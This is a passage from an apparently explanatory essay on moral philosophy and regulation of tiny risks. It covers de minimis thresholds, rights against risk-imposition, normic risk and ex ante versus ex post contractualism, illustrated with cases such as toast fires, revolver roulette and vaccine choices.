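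Suppose that CERN had followed a rule forbidding any risk of catastrophe above a de minimis threshold, whatever the benefits, and that the estimated risk was just below the threshold. One more dissenting professor might have raised the estimate slightly and forced CERN to abandon the experiment. Crossing the threshold makes much less difference if the regulator weighs costs and benefits above it. If the threshold is one in a million, a risk to one person that crosses it goes from counting as nothing to counting as a millionth of an expected death.

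Peterson's vague threshold would avoid the sudden jump, but Stefánsson argues that it creates another problem. A government might receive a series of offers, each of which raises national income and adds a tiny amount to the chance of catastrophe. If the threshold is vague, such a small addition should never turn a negligible risk into a serious one, so each offer looks better than the one before. But after enough offers the risk is clearly serious, and under this rule no income could justify it, so the government should prefer the first offer to the last. Its preferences then form a cycle, and it could keep switching between offers forever. If it avoids the cycle by declaring that neither option is permissible in borderline cases, it can't choose at all.

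Regulators can avoid both the circle and the paralysis by adopting an exact number as a convention, but they must then accept some arbitrary results near the threshold. For ordinary risks to one person, these seem less bad than the ten deaths in the thousand towns.

### What an ideal decision-maker would do

Adler asks whether any leading moral theory would recommend a threshold. He imagines a government official who wants to do what the theory requires and can perform any calculation instantly and without effort. She does not know everything, so she must still deal in probabilities. Adler finds no good reason for her to use a de minimis test.

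His clearest case is *welfare consequentialism*, the view that the aim of morality is to produce outcomes in which people's lives go well. Under this view, the official should choose the act with the highest expected welfare:

Expected welfare of act *A* = Σ *P*(*w* | *A*) × *s*(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, meaning a complete history of the universe. *P*(*w* | *A*) is the probability of that history if she chooses *A*, and *s*(*w*) is a number for how good the history would be. Σ means that she adds up the results for every possible history. *s*(*w*) may be the sum of everyone's well-being, or it may give extra weight to people who are badly off. Adler's argument works either way, and it also works for a theory on which only health matters.

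To check the formula for a cut-off, we can separate the histories in which some particular outcome *O* happens, such as the neighbour's death in a fire, from those in which it does not:

Expected welfare of *A* = *P*(*O* | *A*) × (expected welfare if *O* happens) + (1 − *P*(*O* | *A*)) × (expected welfare if *O* does not happen)

The official weights the neighbour's death in proportion to its probability, so a death that is a thousand times less probable gets a thousandth of the weight. The same formula applies however small the probability is, and the weight reaches zero only when the probability does.

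Money is a crude substitute for welfare, but it helps illustrate this. At $6 million per death, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone counts as a cost of $6,000, a one in a million chance as $6, and a one in a billion chance as 0.6 cents. The ideal official would let people make toast because a round of toast is worth more to them than 0.6 cents, and she would not need to call the risk negligible. If a device could remove the risk for a tenth of a cent per round, she would want people to use it.

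A rule that ignored all one-in-a-billion risks would usually lead to the same decisions as the formula. Adler accepts that a threshold can approximate the formula well, but someone who can apply the formula without effort or expense has no reason to accept even a slightly inaccurate substitute.

This argument depends on expected utility theory, which Adler considers the best available account of how to choose under uncertainty. Smith thinks the theory goes wrong when an enormous harm has a tiny probability. In an example he takes from the philosopher Dylan Balfour, a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance that she will hit a car carrying an important envoy, wreck urgent negotiations and cause a nuclear war. If that extra chance is one in a million billion and the war would kill eight billion people, the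 expected harm is eight millionths of a death, or $48 at the price above, which could easily outweigh the difference between the two grocery bills. Smith thinks it would be absurd to choose a shop on this basis, and he holds that the shopper may ignore the war even if considering it would take no effort.

One could reply that a collision might equally well delay an envoy about to start a war, so the remote possibilities roughly cancel out. But exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and a very small imbalance would be enough to decide where she shops. Smith's example is therefore a real difficulty for expected utility theory, but it gives much less support to a threshold for ordinary risks. A one in a billion chance of killing one neighbour does not overwhelm the other considerations, and the official can include it in her calculation without reaching strange conclusions.

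### Rights and contracts

A threshold might seem to fit better in a theory of rights, since it is natural to think that a very slight risk to someone does not wrong her. Some rights theorists hold that an act wrongs a person only if it actually harms her. Adler asks whether they should also require the act to have been risky enough. He imagines someone who, for thrills, plays a version of Russian roulette on another person with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills her, it would be strange to say that her death was so unlikely that the player did not wrong her.

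A rights theorist could apply the threshold only to people who do not intend to impose a risk, arguing that their acts, unlike the game with the bomb, usually have some benefit. Adler replies that the theorist should then consider the benefit directly. He describes a chemical that does nothing to most people but shortens the lives of those with a very rare mutation. A second form also shortens their lives, but greatly improves their health while they live. A polluter releases one of the two, and someone with the mutation dies early. The theorist may excuse the polluter if he released the beneficial form, but with a threshold would have to excuse him in either case, because the mutation is so rare.

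Other theorists, notably David McCarthy, hold that imposing a risk can infringe a right whether or not any harm follows. McCarthy explicitly rejects a threshold. He thinks every risk of death, however small, infringes the right, but large enough benefits can justify the infringement. Adler applies this view to a factory that could save money by using a dirtier process. The table gives his original example and two variations.

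| Factory | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year | Cost of the deaths at $6 million each | Yearly savings | Savings divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 |
| Risk a hundred times smaller | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $70 million | 117 |
| Risk and savings both a hundred times smaller | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $700,000 | 1.17 |

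A theory of rights must require benefits to exceed costs by a good margin, or it would differ little from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Adler assumes that savings of 1.17 times the cost are not enough to justify the deaths, but that savings of 117 times the cost plausibly are. The factory with the smaller risk may then use the dirty process if it saves $70 million a year, but not if it saves $700,000. The most exposed person faces the same one in a million risk in both cases, so no threshold for individual risk could allow one and forbid the other.

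Adler also considers *contractarianism*, the view that moral requirements are those people would agree to in a hypothetical contract. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person making the contract would maximize their own expected utility. Their calculations would have no cut-off, for the same reason that the official's has none. In the thousand towns, a pesticide worth $50,000 to each town is worth $5 to each resident, while the risk costs her $6. If all the residents value the risk this way, they would all reject the pesticide. A government that ignored the risk would approve it against everybody's wishes. Adler conjectures, without a full proof, that any government procedure with a de minimis test will sometimes do this.

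The philosopher John Rawls thought that people making the contract would judge each option by the worst that could happen to them. This would make them pay more attention to remote possibilities, since even an outcome with a one in a trillion chance could be the worst. They would be indifferent to a small change in the probability of that outcome, but not because the change is small. They would also be indifferent between a 1 percent chance and a 51 percent chance of dying young from a painful disease.

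Adler leaves some contractarian theories unresolved, including those in which people agree on general rules instead of judging each decision separately. This gap matters because a regulator's threshold is a general rule. People might well agree to one if they expected fallible officials to apply it, but their reason would be the officials' limitations, so it would not apply to an ideal official.

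### Saving effort

No official could use the formula for expected welfare because, as Adler notes, a human brain cannot store even one complete history of the universe, let alone all the possible ones. Officials have to work with a few outcomes and simplified models, and a threshold is one way to simplify further. It can be used to drop outcomes from the calculation or to screen out hazards before a full study.

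Screening hazards can cost more than it saves. Suppose a full study costs $1 million and a screening test costs $200,000. If the test dismisses half of all hazards, the average cost falls to $700,000. If it dismisses only a tenth of them, the average rises to $1.1 million, and the agency would do better to study everything. Saving money is also not enough to justify a method, since deciding every case by flipping a coin would be cheaper still. Finally, ignoring many small risks can add up to ignoring a large one. If a levee can fail in a hundred different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and no two can happen at once, an engineer who ignores them all has ignored a 10 percent chance that the levee fails.

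Adler therefore thinks that some thresholds are probably justified by the effort they save, but that nobody has a good method for telling which. To know whether a shortcut is worth taking, an official would have to compare its results with those of the full analysis, and once she had done the full analysis the shortcut would save her nothing. She could use a simpler method to choose between the two, but then she would need a reason to trust that method. Economists have a theory of when information is worth gathering, which could help her decide whether to run an experiment. But Adler points out that the theory assumes the same calculations have already been done, so she can't use it to decide whether to spend another month thinking.

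Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a properly applied threshold would not save effort, because officials would have to apply it to the whole population over time. They acknowledge that Adler claims only that saving effort might justify a threshold.

Adler's difficulty is serious for anyone who wants to prove that a threshold is the best possible shortcut, but agencies could accept weaker evidence. An agency could take a random sample of the hazards it had screened out, study those fully, and see how many deaths it had overlooked. This would cost much less than studying every hazard, and would at least show if the threshold was far too high. Sampling would not help much with dangers that the full studies also miss, and it could justify a threshold only for agencies whose studies are expensive.

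Adler mentions one other possible defence. Officials may bend a vague standard to suit an industry or their own agency, and a fixed number might restrain them. He doubts it would, because a risk threshold is harder to check than a speed limit of 55 miles an hour or the rule that a president must be at least 35 years old. To check whether a risk is below one in a million, a court has to examine the agency's risk assessment, and experts regularly disagree about whether such assessments are correct.

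## A right not to be put at risk

If people have a right not to be put at risk, an official's convenience would be a poor reason to ignore a risk to them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Killing a neighbour plainly violates her rights. Playing Russian roulette on her seems to violate them too, even if she survives. Making toast next door also gives her some chance of dying, but it does not seem to violate her rights. McCarthy (1997) reports in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that Nozick found it "difficult to see" how any theory of natural rights could solve the problem.

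McCarthy calls the simplest answer the *Risk Thesis*, the claim that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on her, however slight. In the city of a million people, where each act could kill anybody, each of the year's 3.65 billion risky acts would infringe about a million people's rights. The acts would therefore cause 3.65 deaths a year and about 3.65 million billion infringements.

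The paralysis problem follows in four steps:

1. Everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on her.
2. Nearly every ordinary act imposes some risk of harm on somebody.
3. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
4. Nearly every ordinary act is therefore wrong.

Ordinary acts carry some risk, so some rights theorists hold that people have a right only against high risks. Others, including McCarthy, accept a right against all risks but deny that infringing it is always wrong.

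### A right against high risks only

Under the *High Risk Thesis*, people have a right only against risks above a threshold, which Smith sets at one in 500,000 for the sake of argument. On this view, making toast infringes nobody's rights because the risk it imposes on others is below the threshold.

Smith tests the High Risk Thesis with a milder version of Russian roulette. A man has 100,000 revolvers, and one chamber in one of them holds a bullet. He picks a revolver at random and plays roulette with it on a sleeping woman. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000, so the thesis implies that he has not infringed her rights. Yet his act has the usual features of an infringement. No amount of fun could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop him, and the state could punish him afterwards. Lowering the risk threshold doesn't solve the problem, because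 he can always add revolvers. With about 167 million of them, the woman's risk is one in a billion, the same as Smith's figure for toast.

People may condemn the man partly because they would never trust his count of the revolvers. Anyone who walked into the bedroom would see a gun at a sleeper's head and know nothing about the other 99,999. But this probably doesn't explain all of the reaction. Smith is inclined to think that even extreme force could be justified. That seems doubtful if the risk really is one in a billion, but most people would still regard the act as worse than making breakfast.

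McCarthy's counterexample, adapted from McKerlie's *Rights and Risk* (1986), concerns many victims instead of one. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, or in a river with a million people living downstream. The table uses Smith's numbers for this case.

| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
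| Each person's risk of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that somebody suffers harm | 0.1 percent | About 63 percent |
| Expected number of people harmed | 0.001 | 1 |
| Infringements under the High Risk Thesis | 1 | 0 |
| Infringements under the Risk Thesis | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms somebody is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, which is almost exactly 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2 percent. The High Risk Thesis still favours the river, because no one downstream bears a risk above the threshold. In McCarthy's original example, the neighbour's risk is 1 in 100,000, so the river's expected harm is 100,000 times the pond's.

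A defender of the High Risk Thesis could reply that rights are only part of morality, and that the man should avoid the river because of its expected harm. This is a reasonable answer to the river case, but it doesn't work for roulette, because with enough revolvers the expected harm is smaller than that of making toast.

### Reasons that outweigh rights

McCarthy keeps the Risk Thesis and argues that people may sometimes infringe a right. Suppose a man falls ill and can save his life only by taking medicine that belongs to a neighbour who is away. He may take it, but McCarthy follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in pointing out that he would owe her compensation. That would be hard to explain if her right to the medicine did not cover emergencies, because he would then have infringed no right.

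Even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, allowed that preventing a catastrophe might justify infringing them. Warren (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick implicitly relied on a restricted conception of rights.

McCarthy also takes from Thomson what he calls the *Trade-off Idea*, that a person may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so the good required rises with the risk. Ordinary activities need to produce very little good to be justified. Speeding normally doesn't produce enough, though it might if the driver is taking a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent would normally be wrong whatever the benefit.

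McCarthy doesn't specify how large the margin must be, but making toast could be permissible even if the margin were large. At Adler's figure of $6 million per death, a one in a billion risk of death is a burden of 0.6 cents. Even if the good had to be a hundred times the burden, making a round of toast would be permissible if it were worth 60 cents to the person eating it.

Under his theory, it is also wrong to dump the chemical in the river, because that would infringe a million people's rights instead of one person's. But the number of infringements alone can't determine which choice is worse. If only two people lived downstream and each faced a one in a billion risk, using the river would still infringe more people's rights than using the pond, though the expected harm would be 500,000 times smaller. McCarthy needs a way to combine the burdens, and he admits that aggregation in theories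 of rights is "notoriously unclear".

Smith and other philosophers object that the Risk Thesis devalues rights. Most people have only trivial reasons for making toast. If such reasons can justify infringing the neighbour's rights, her rights must count for very little. A person could accept the medicine case and still deny that wanting toast instead of bread is ever a good enough reason to infringe a right.

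McCarthy suspects that people object to trivial infringements because they still half believe that rights are absolute. He also thinks that people take risks less seriously than they should, especially small risks to large numbers of people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. The thesis is part of a philosophical explanation of what people may do, and he does not recommend that everyone start complaining about infringements in public debate.

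The objection still has some force. A hungry man may not take a cent from his neighbour's purse because he would enjoy some toast, even though a cent is only slightly more than the 0.6 cents at which we priced the risk. McCarthy could answer that the man should ask her for the cent. In McCarthy's view, people should normally seek consent before infringing a right, unless doing so would be unduly onerous, as it often is when a risk falls on many people or on strangers. This answer works well for a driver, but less well for a toaster owner with one neighbour, because he could ask her once for permission to use it from then on.

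### Roulette and intentions

The Trade-off Idea alone does not explain why roulette is worse than an equally risky ordinary act. In McCarthy's example, a man enjoys a Sunday drive that gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one in a million chance of dying. He would get the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with a bullet in one of a million chambers. The benefit and the burden are the same in both cases, but many people would permit only the drive.

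McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in the man's intentions. A roulette player intends to impose a risk, while a driver merely foresees one. Smith replies with two cases about toast. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice if he plays low-risk roulette on a neighbour. He only wants the toast, but playing for it seems hardly better than playing for fun. In the other, a man who doesn't want any toast switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk on the neighbour. He is malicious, but she may not break his fingers to stop him, and it would be cruel to punish him. Intentions may matter, but these cases suggest that they don't explain most of the difference.

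Nozick proposed that roulette, unlike driving or mining, has no value to society and is not an important part of normal life. Smith also doubts that this explains why roulette is worse. Making toast would not become as bad as roulette if few people owned toasters. Nor would roulette become acceptable if a town made it a cherished tradition, like the deadly lottery in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

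McCarthy also suggests that people may use force only to prevent impermissible infringements, and only in proportion to the risk, so nobody may forcibly stop a neighbour from lighting a gas stove. A superintelligence with similar authority could accept the Risk Thesis without banning people from making toast. But its task would be much broader than preventing harm, because it would have to judge whether the benefits of each act, including small ones such as enjoying breakfast, sufficiently outweighed the risk.

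### Paying for risks

If infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, as in the medicine case, the toast-maker seems to owe his neighbour something every morning. McCarthy considers two rules. Under the *Direct Payment Rule*, the toast-maker would pay her for each risk as he imposed it. Under the *Natural Lottery Rule*, he would owe her full compensation, but only if the risk resulted in harm.

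McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule for most risks. He argues that a guarantee of full compensation leaves the neighbour no worse off whether or not the harm occurs, so the guarantee itself compensates her for the risk. The rule also works without anyone knowing the probability of harm, and in the city it would require three or four settlements a year instead of 3.65 billion.

The rule is stricter than negligence law, under which a driver who takes reasonable care usually owes nothing to someone she injures. The legal philosophers Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have argued that closely related ideas are incompatible with that law. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta argue that these objections fail against McCarthy's version.

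Sune Holm, a philosopher whose work Smith discusses, doubts that either a threshold or compensation can solve the paralysis problem. He thinks both have serious practical difficulties, and that McCarthy's compensation proposal brings the paralysis back. This could happen if people are unable to guarantee compensation. Nozick had asked how a person could know that he would be able to afford it. Few people have $6 million, so most would not be allowed to make toast if they could impose only risks for which they could guarantee compensation.

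Insurance would solve much of this problem. Ignoring the insurer's costs, $6 million of cover for a one-in-a-billion risk would cost 0.6 cents, or about $22 a year for someone who imposes ten such risks a day. But insurance can't compensate someone who dies. If a fire killed the neighbour, the money would go to her relatives. Only a payment in advance would reach her, which would require the billions of tiny settlements that the Natural Lottery Rule was meant to avoid.

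Holm concludes that the paralysis problem seems to rule out a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain which threshold matters morally.

Nozick gives another reason why compensation may not be enough. Suppose a man announces that he may break a woman's arm in the next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully compensate her for the injury, she would spend the month jumping at noises. Other people would be afraid too, and those he never attacked would receive nothing for their fear. Nozick therefore thinks that society may prohibit such acts outright.

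This reasoning might also distinguish playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger from using a toaster. People who knew that strangers could lawfully aim revolvers at them while they slept would be frightened, even if any particular victim slept through it. Hardly anyone is frightened of a neighbour's toaster. Nozick was unsure how fundamental his explanation was, because people who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them as normal, as people may already have done, to some extent, with the danger from cars.

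### Normic risk

Smith proposes a threshold for the right, based on *normic risk* rather than probability. The normic risk of an outcome depends on how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) had discussed normic risk as one of several legitimate ways to understand risk.

If the roulette player shot the sleeper, nobody would need a special explanation. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and that one was as normal as any other. Similarly, some sequence of numbers has to win a lottery, and no sequence needs more explanation than another. If making toast killed the neighbour, however, people would ask how it happened. They would want to know whether the wiring was faulty or something flammable was beside the toaster, and why the owner had failed to put out the fire or raise the alarm.

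Smith makes the idea more precise by ranking possible worlds. The most normal worlds have a rank of 0, the next most normal a rank of 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the difference between two ranks:

Abnormality of the harm = (lowest rank of any world in which the act causes the harm) − (lowest rank of any world in which the act takes place)

Suppose that the most normal worlds in which someone makes toast have a rank of 0, and the most normal worlds in which the toast kills the neighbour have a rank of 3. Her death then has an abnormality of 3. The sleeper's death has an abnormality of 0, because the man kills her in some of the most normal worlds in which he plays roulette. An abnormality of 0 is the highest possible normic risk, and adding revolvers does not reduce it.

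Under the *Normic High Risk Thesis*, people have a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm when the abnormality of that harm is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, roulette infringes the right and making toast does not. Smith still accepts that probability matters. Doubling the number of revolvers halves the probabilistic risk but leaves the normic risk at its maximum. This could explain why extra revolvers seem to make the act less bad, but never as innocent as making toast.

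It is less obvious why rights should depend on normalcy. Smith tentatively points to responsibility. If the toast starts a fatal fire, the death is partly due to circumstances that the person who made it did not know about and could not control, so he is not fully responsible. A roulette player would be fully responsible for killing the sleeper, however many revolvers he had chosen from.

### Why normic risks do not add up

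The probability that somebody in a group will suffer harm usually grows with the group. Abnormality works differently. If a harm to Carol has an abnormality of 3 and a harm to David has an abnormality of 5, then the most normal world in which at least one of them suffers harm has a rank of 3. The risk to the group is simply the risk to its most exposed member:

Abnormality of harm to somebody = the lowest of the members' individual abnormalities

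If a million people each face a harm with an abnormality of 3, the group therefore faces a harm with the same abnormality. A group can't be at high normic risk unless at least one of its members is. This rules out distributed risk, as in the river case, where each person's risk is low but somebody is likely to suffer harm.

On Smith's theory, whether dumping the chemical in the river infringes people's rights depends on how the chemical would reach them. If the amount each person swallows varies within a normal range, and amounts at the top of that range are harmful, nobody's injury would need a special explanation. Everyone downstream would then be at maximal normic risk. Dumping the chemical in the river would infringe a million people's rights, and the pond would be the better choice.

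But suppose the river runs through private land behind a high fence, and trespassers face prosecution. If somebody were hurt, people would ask why she had climbed the fence. The normic risk could be low for everyone, even if so many people lived nearby that there was a 63 percent chance that somebody would trespass and get hurt. Smith's theory then implies that the river is morally preferable to the pond, all else equal. He accepts this, partly because a trespasser would share the responsibility. He suggests that anyone who still thinks the river is worse should appeal to something other than rights.

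That is a large concession for a theory meant to decide which risks a regulator may leave alone. If ten times as many people lived behind the fence, the chance that somebody came to harm would be 99.995 percent, but the normic risk would be no higher. In the city, fatal toast fires would infringe nobody's rights no matter how many people made toast. The theory avoids paralysis in these cases by leaving the deaths outside the scope of rights.

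The Normic High Risk Thesis may also fail to avoid paralysis in other cases. Suppose the linear model of radiation is correct, so even the smallest dose can cause cancer. Which cell the radiation damages seems as much a matter of chance as which chamber of a revolver holds the bullet. Someone who exposed his neighbour to a trace of radiation, with a one in a trillion chance of killing her, would impose the maximum normic risk and infringe her rights, while someone who used a toaster a thousand times as dangerous would not. Exhaust fumes and colds may work in much the same way. If so, the thesis would permit using a toaster but forbid driving to work or visiting a friend while you have a cold.

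### Objections to normic risk

*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) presents Smith's version of the de minimis principle, under which a person may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and weigh the rest by their probabilities. The most detailed criticisms are of this version, but they are also relevant to the right against risk because both theories use abnormality to determine which risks matter.

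Smith's theory of choice has an advantage over a probability threshold. Suppose a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. If the owner ignores anything below 1 in 15,000, she may ignore each type considered separately, but not asbestos as a whole. The thousand town councils had a similar difficulty with their pesticide. On Smith's theory, finding asbestos is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two types, so it doesn't matter how she divides the possibilities.

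In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) argue that the normic version still violates statewise dominance, as in the playground paints case. They add that it would let people ignore risks that are cheap to treat. Diabetes and an underactive thyroid, for example, are abnormal conditions, but inexpensive treatment prevents serious harm. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A disease may depart from healthy functioning and still need no special explanation in a patient who has its symptoms.

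Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and mention Lyme disease, which may cause no clear symptoms early on. Smith imagines someone booking a trip abroad who has no symptoms and no sign of a tick bite. He thinks she may reasonably ignore the possibility that she has Lyme disease, although she is free to consider it. If she found a bite, her having the disease would need less explanation, and she might no longer be entitled to ignore that possibility.

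This is convincing for the traveller but less so for a health service. Many countries test all newborn babies for an underactive thyroid, although most babies with the condition look healthy at birth. In a large population, officials can be almost certain that some babies have it. Smith's theory would permit them to run the tests, but it might also permit them to ignore the condition in every baby.

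Lundgren and Stefánsson also imagine a cancer that requires an abnormal but common precondition. A threshold based on abnormality could let a decision-maker ignore a high probability of death. Smith notes in a footnote that people could have a right against high probabilities of harm as well as a right against high normic risks, which may answer the objection as it applies to rights. The combined view would protect the cancer victims, but it would not cover the fenced river, where each person's risk is low in both senses.

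Their remaining objection is that the worst outcomes may be the most abnormal. Radon can come from building materials as well as from the ground, usually in small amounts. An extreme concentration would be both unusual and especially dangerous, so Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that Smith's theory would ignore it. Smith replies that knowing radon levels are low on average does not make a high level in one sample need special explanation. If careful tests had found no radioactivity, a high level would need explaining, and ignoring it might then be reasonable. He concedes that his theory sometimes ignores extreme dangers, but thinks it should, as in the case of the shopper and the nuclear war.

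Normic risk's usefulness to a regulator also depends on whether anyone can rank abnormality reliably. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a seminar paper on the KTH website, contains the objection that the need for explanation is a poor guide to normalcy, since abnormal events may need no special explanation in abnormal situations. Smith's ranking partly deals with this because it measures a harm's abnormality relative to the act and the evidence. The paper also argues that ranking outcomes by normalcy takes more knowledge than estimating their probabilities. This seems a serious problem for officials, who can use accident records to help estimate the probability of a fire but have nothing comparable for its abnormality.

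The philosophers Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson make a more basic objection, that risks do add up. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, Smith (2026) argues that a new interpretation of maximal normic risk can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

### Is a risk itself a harm?

The sleeper who never learns about the roulette has borne a risk but, on the usual view, suffered no harm. Smith cites Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek for the opposing view that imposing even a pure risk on someone harms her, because it frustrates her interests or diminishes her autonomy.

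A hidden trap suggests how imposing a risk could reduce someone's autonomy. If someone hides a trap on one of two paths through a wood, a walker has one safe route instead of two, even if she was never going to take the dangerous one. It is harder to identify an option that the sleeper has lost. A one in a billion risk from toast makes the neighbour only very slightly less safe, so if it is a harm, it is an extremely small one.

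Perry, among others, denies that a risk is itself a harm. A sceptic can point out that once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or not. If it isn't, pulling the trigger does nothing to the sleeper. The one in six chance then describes what an observer knows about the gun, and it is unclear how an observer's knowledge could set back her interests.

Thomas Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, explains why the question matters. Suppose an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If a risk is not a harm, a drunk driver who passes a pedestrian without touching or frightening her has not harmed her, and people who condemn his driving would need another explanation of what was wrong with it.

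Whether risks are harms matters less to someone with authority to prevent harm. If they are not, she may still stop the drunk driver to prevent the harm he might do. If they are, anyone who makes toast harms the neighbour, and the problem of paralysis returns in a new form. Smith likewise thinks that treating risks as harms would require philosophers to restate the problems without immediately solving them.

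It could also lead to double counting. If each risk in the city were a further harm equal to its expected harm, the yearly total would be equivalent to 7.3 deaths instead of 3.65, although no more people would die. McCarthy encounters a similar problem with compensation, because an injured person might claim once for the injury and again for the risk. He avoids it by recognizing only the right against risk. On his view, knowingly harming someone counts as imposing a risk on her with a probability of one.

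## One act that puts many people at slight risk

McCarthy condemned dumping the chemical in the river, but he had no settled way to combine a million small burdens. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, does not combine them. It holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. To choose between two policies, a contractualist finds the strongest complaint that any one person has against each, and picks the policy with the weaker one.

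*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes a rescuer who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of people a mild headache. Nobody's complaint about a headache is nearly as strong as Ann's, so the rescuer should save Ann even if a billion people have headaches. Scanlon's own example is a technician who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes and upset millions of viewers, but none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

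The harms in these examples are certain, but almost no real act is certain to harm anyone. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even when someone aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the gun may misfire. She argues that many of the principles contractualists propose are aggregation under a different name, and that the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

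Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint against a risk. Johann Frick, Rahul Kumar and Aaron James defend *ex ante* contractualism, on which the strength of each person's complaint depends on her prospects before the outcome is known. A one in a billion chance of death gives her a billionth of the complaint that certain death would. On *ex post* contractualism, the complaint of the person whom the act will in fact hurt counts in full, even if nobody yet knows who she is. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's work.

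### Three vaccines

Frick compared the two views in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive a vaccine, and every available vaccine has a serious drawback.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg vaccine | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
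| Lottery vaccine | Gives each child a separate 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed, and otherwise fails | 1,000 | A 0.1 percent chance of death | Death |
| Genotype vaccine | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but fails for 1,000 known children with a particular genotype | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

The ex ante view ranks the lottery vaccine first, the leg vaccine second and the genotype vaccine last. The ex post view ranks the leg vaccine first. Nobody can tell which children the lottery vaccine would fail, but some child would almost certainly die, because the chance that it would fail none of them is less than 1 in 10^430. That child would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. The same is true of the genotype vaccine, so Rüger thinks the ex post view would probably treat these two vaccines as equally bad.

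Frick considers this a mistake. A government that chose the genotype vaccine would be abandoning particular children it knew would die. If it chose the lottery vaccine, it would know that some children would die, but not which ones.

He defends the lottery vaccine by first considering one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The leg vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the lottery vaccine 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the lottery vaccine. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens, the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. The general rule, called the *ex ante Pareto principle*, is to choose an option if it offers every person higher expected well-being than any other option does.

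Rüger's illustrative value of 8 for life with a paralysed leg is probably too low. With that value, the lottery vaccine would be better for Ann until her chance of dying reached 20 percent, so the ex ante view would accept nearly 200,000 deaths to save a million legs. Few parents would accept a risk that high for their child. But the argument doesn't depend on this value, because with a 0.1 percent chance of death, the lottery vaccine is better for Ann as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99.

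Each vaccinated child gets both the benefit and the risk, but when someone makes toast, he gets the breakfast while his neighbour bears the risk, so the toast can't be defended as best for her. The ex ante view can still permit it, because at $6 million per death her complaint is worth only 0.6 cents. On that view, the river is also preferable to the pond, since the strongest complaint downstream is a thousand times weaker than the neighbour's. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine activities that benefit society but put people at risk, and criticizes how ex ante contractualism treats their victims' claims to compensation.

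### Known and unknown victims

Rüger changes one detail of the genotype vaccine. Doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom the vaccine will fail, but a computer breakdown has destroyed the names and nobody can recover them. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, the same as with the lottery vaccine. The strongest ex ante complaint is therefore a thousandth as strong as when identified children faced certain death, which makes the genotype vaccine preferable to the leg vaccine. If someone did recover the names, using the genotype vaccine would become impermissible again, although the same 1,000 children would die either way.

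Frick discusses a similar case in which the government could identify the children, but only with a very expensive test. He thinks it may use the vaccine without the test, because there are reasonable limits to what it must spend to learn about each child. A cheap test would remove this justification, so better prediction could change what the ex ante view permits.

Rüger also imagines two genotype vaccines, each of which will fail a different group of 1,000 unidentified children. The government picks one at random, but before anyone receives it, the names of the children it will fail become known. Switching to the other vaccine would save these children, but 1,000 unidentified others would die. Rüger thinks switching would arbitrarily favour the first group, since nothing about the vaccines has changed. The ex ante view seems to require the switch, because the named children are now certain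 to die under the chosen vaccine, while each child's chance of dying under the other is still about 0.1 percent.

### Deciding with full information

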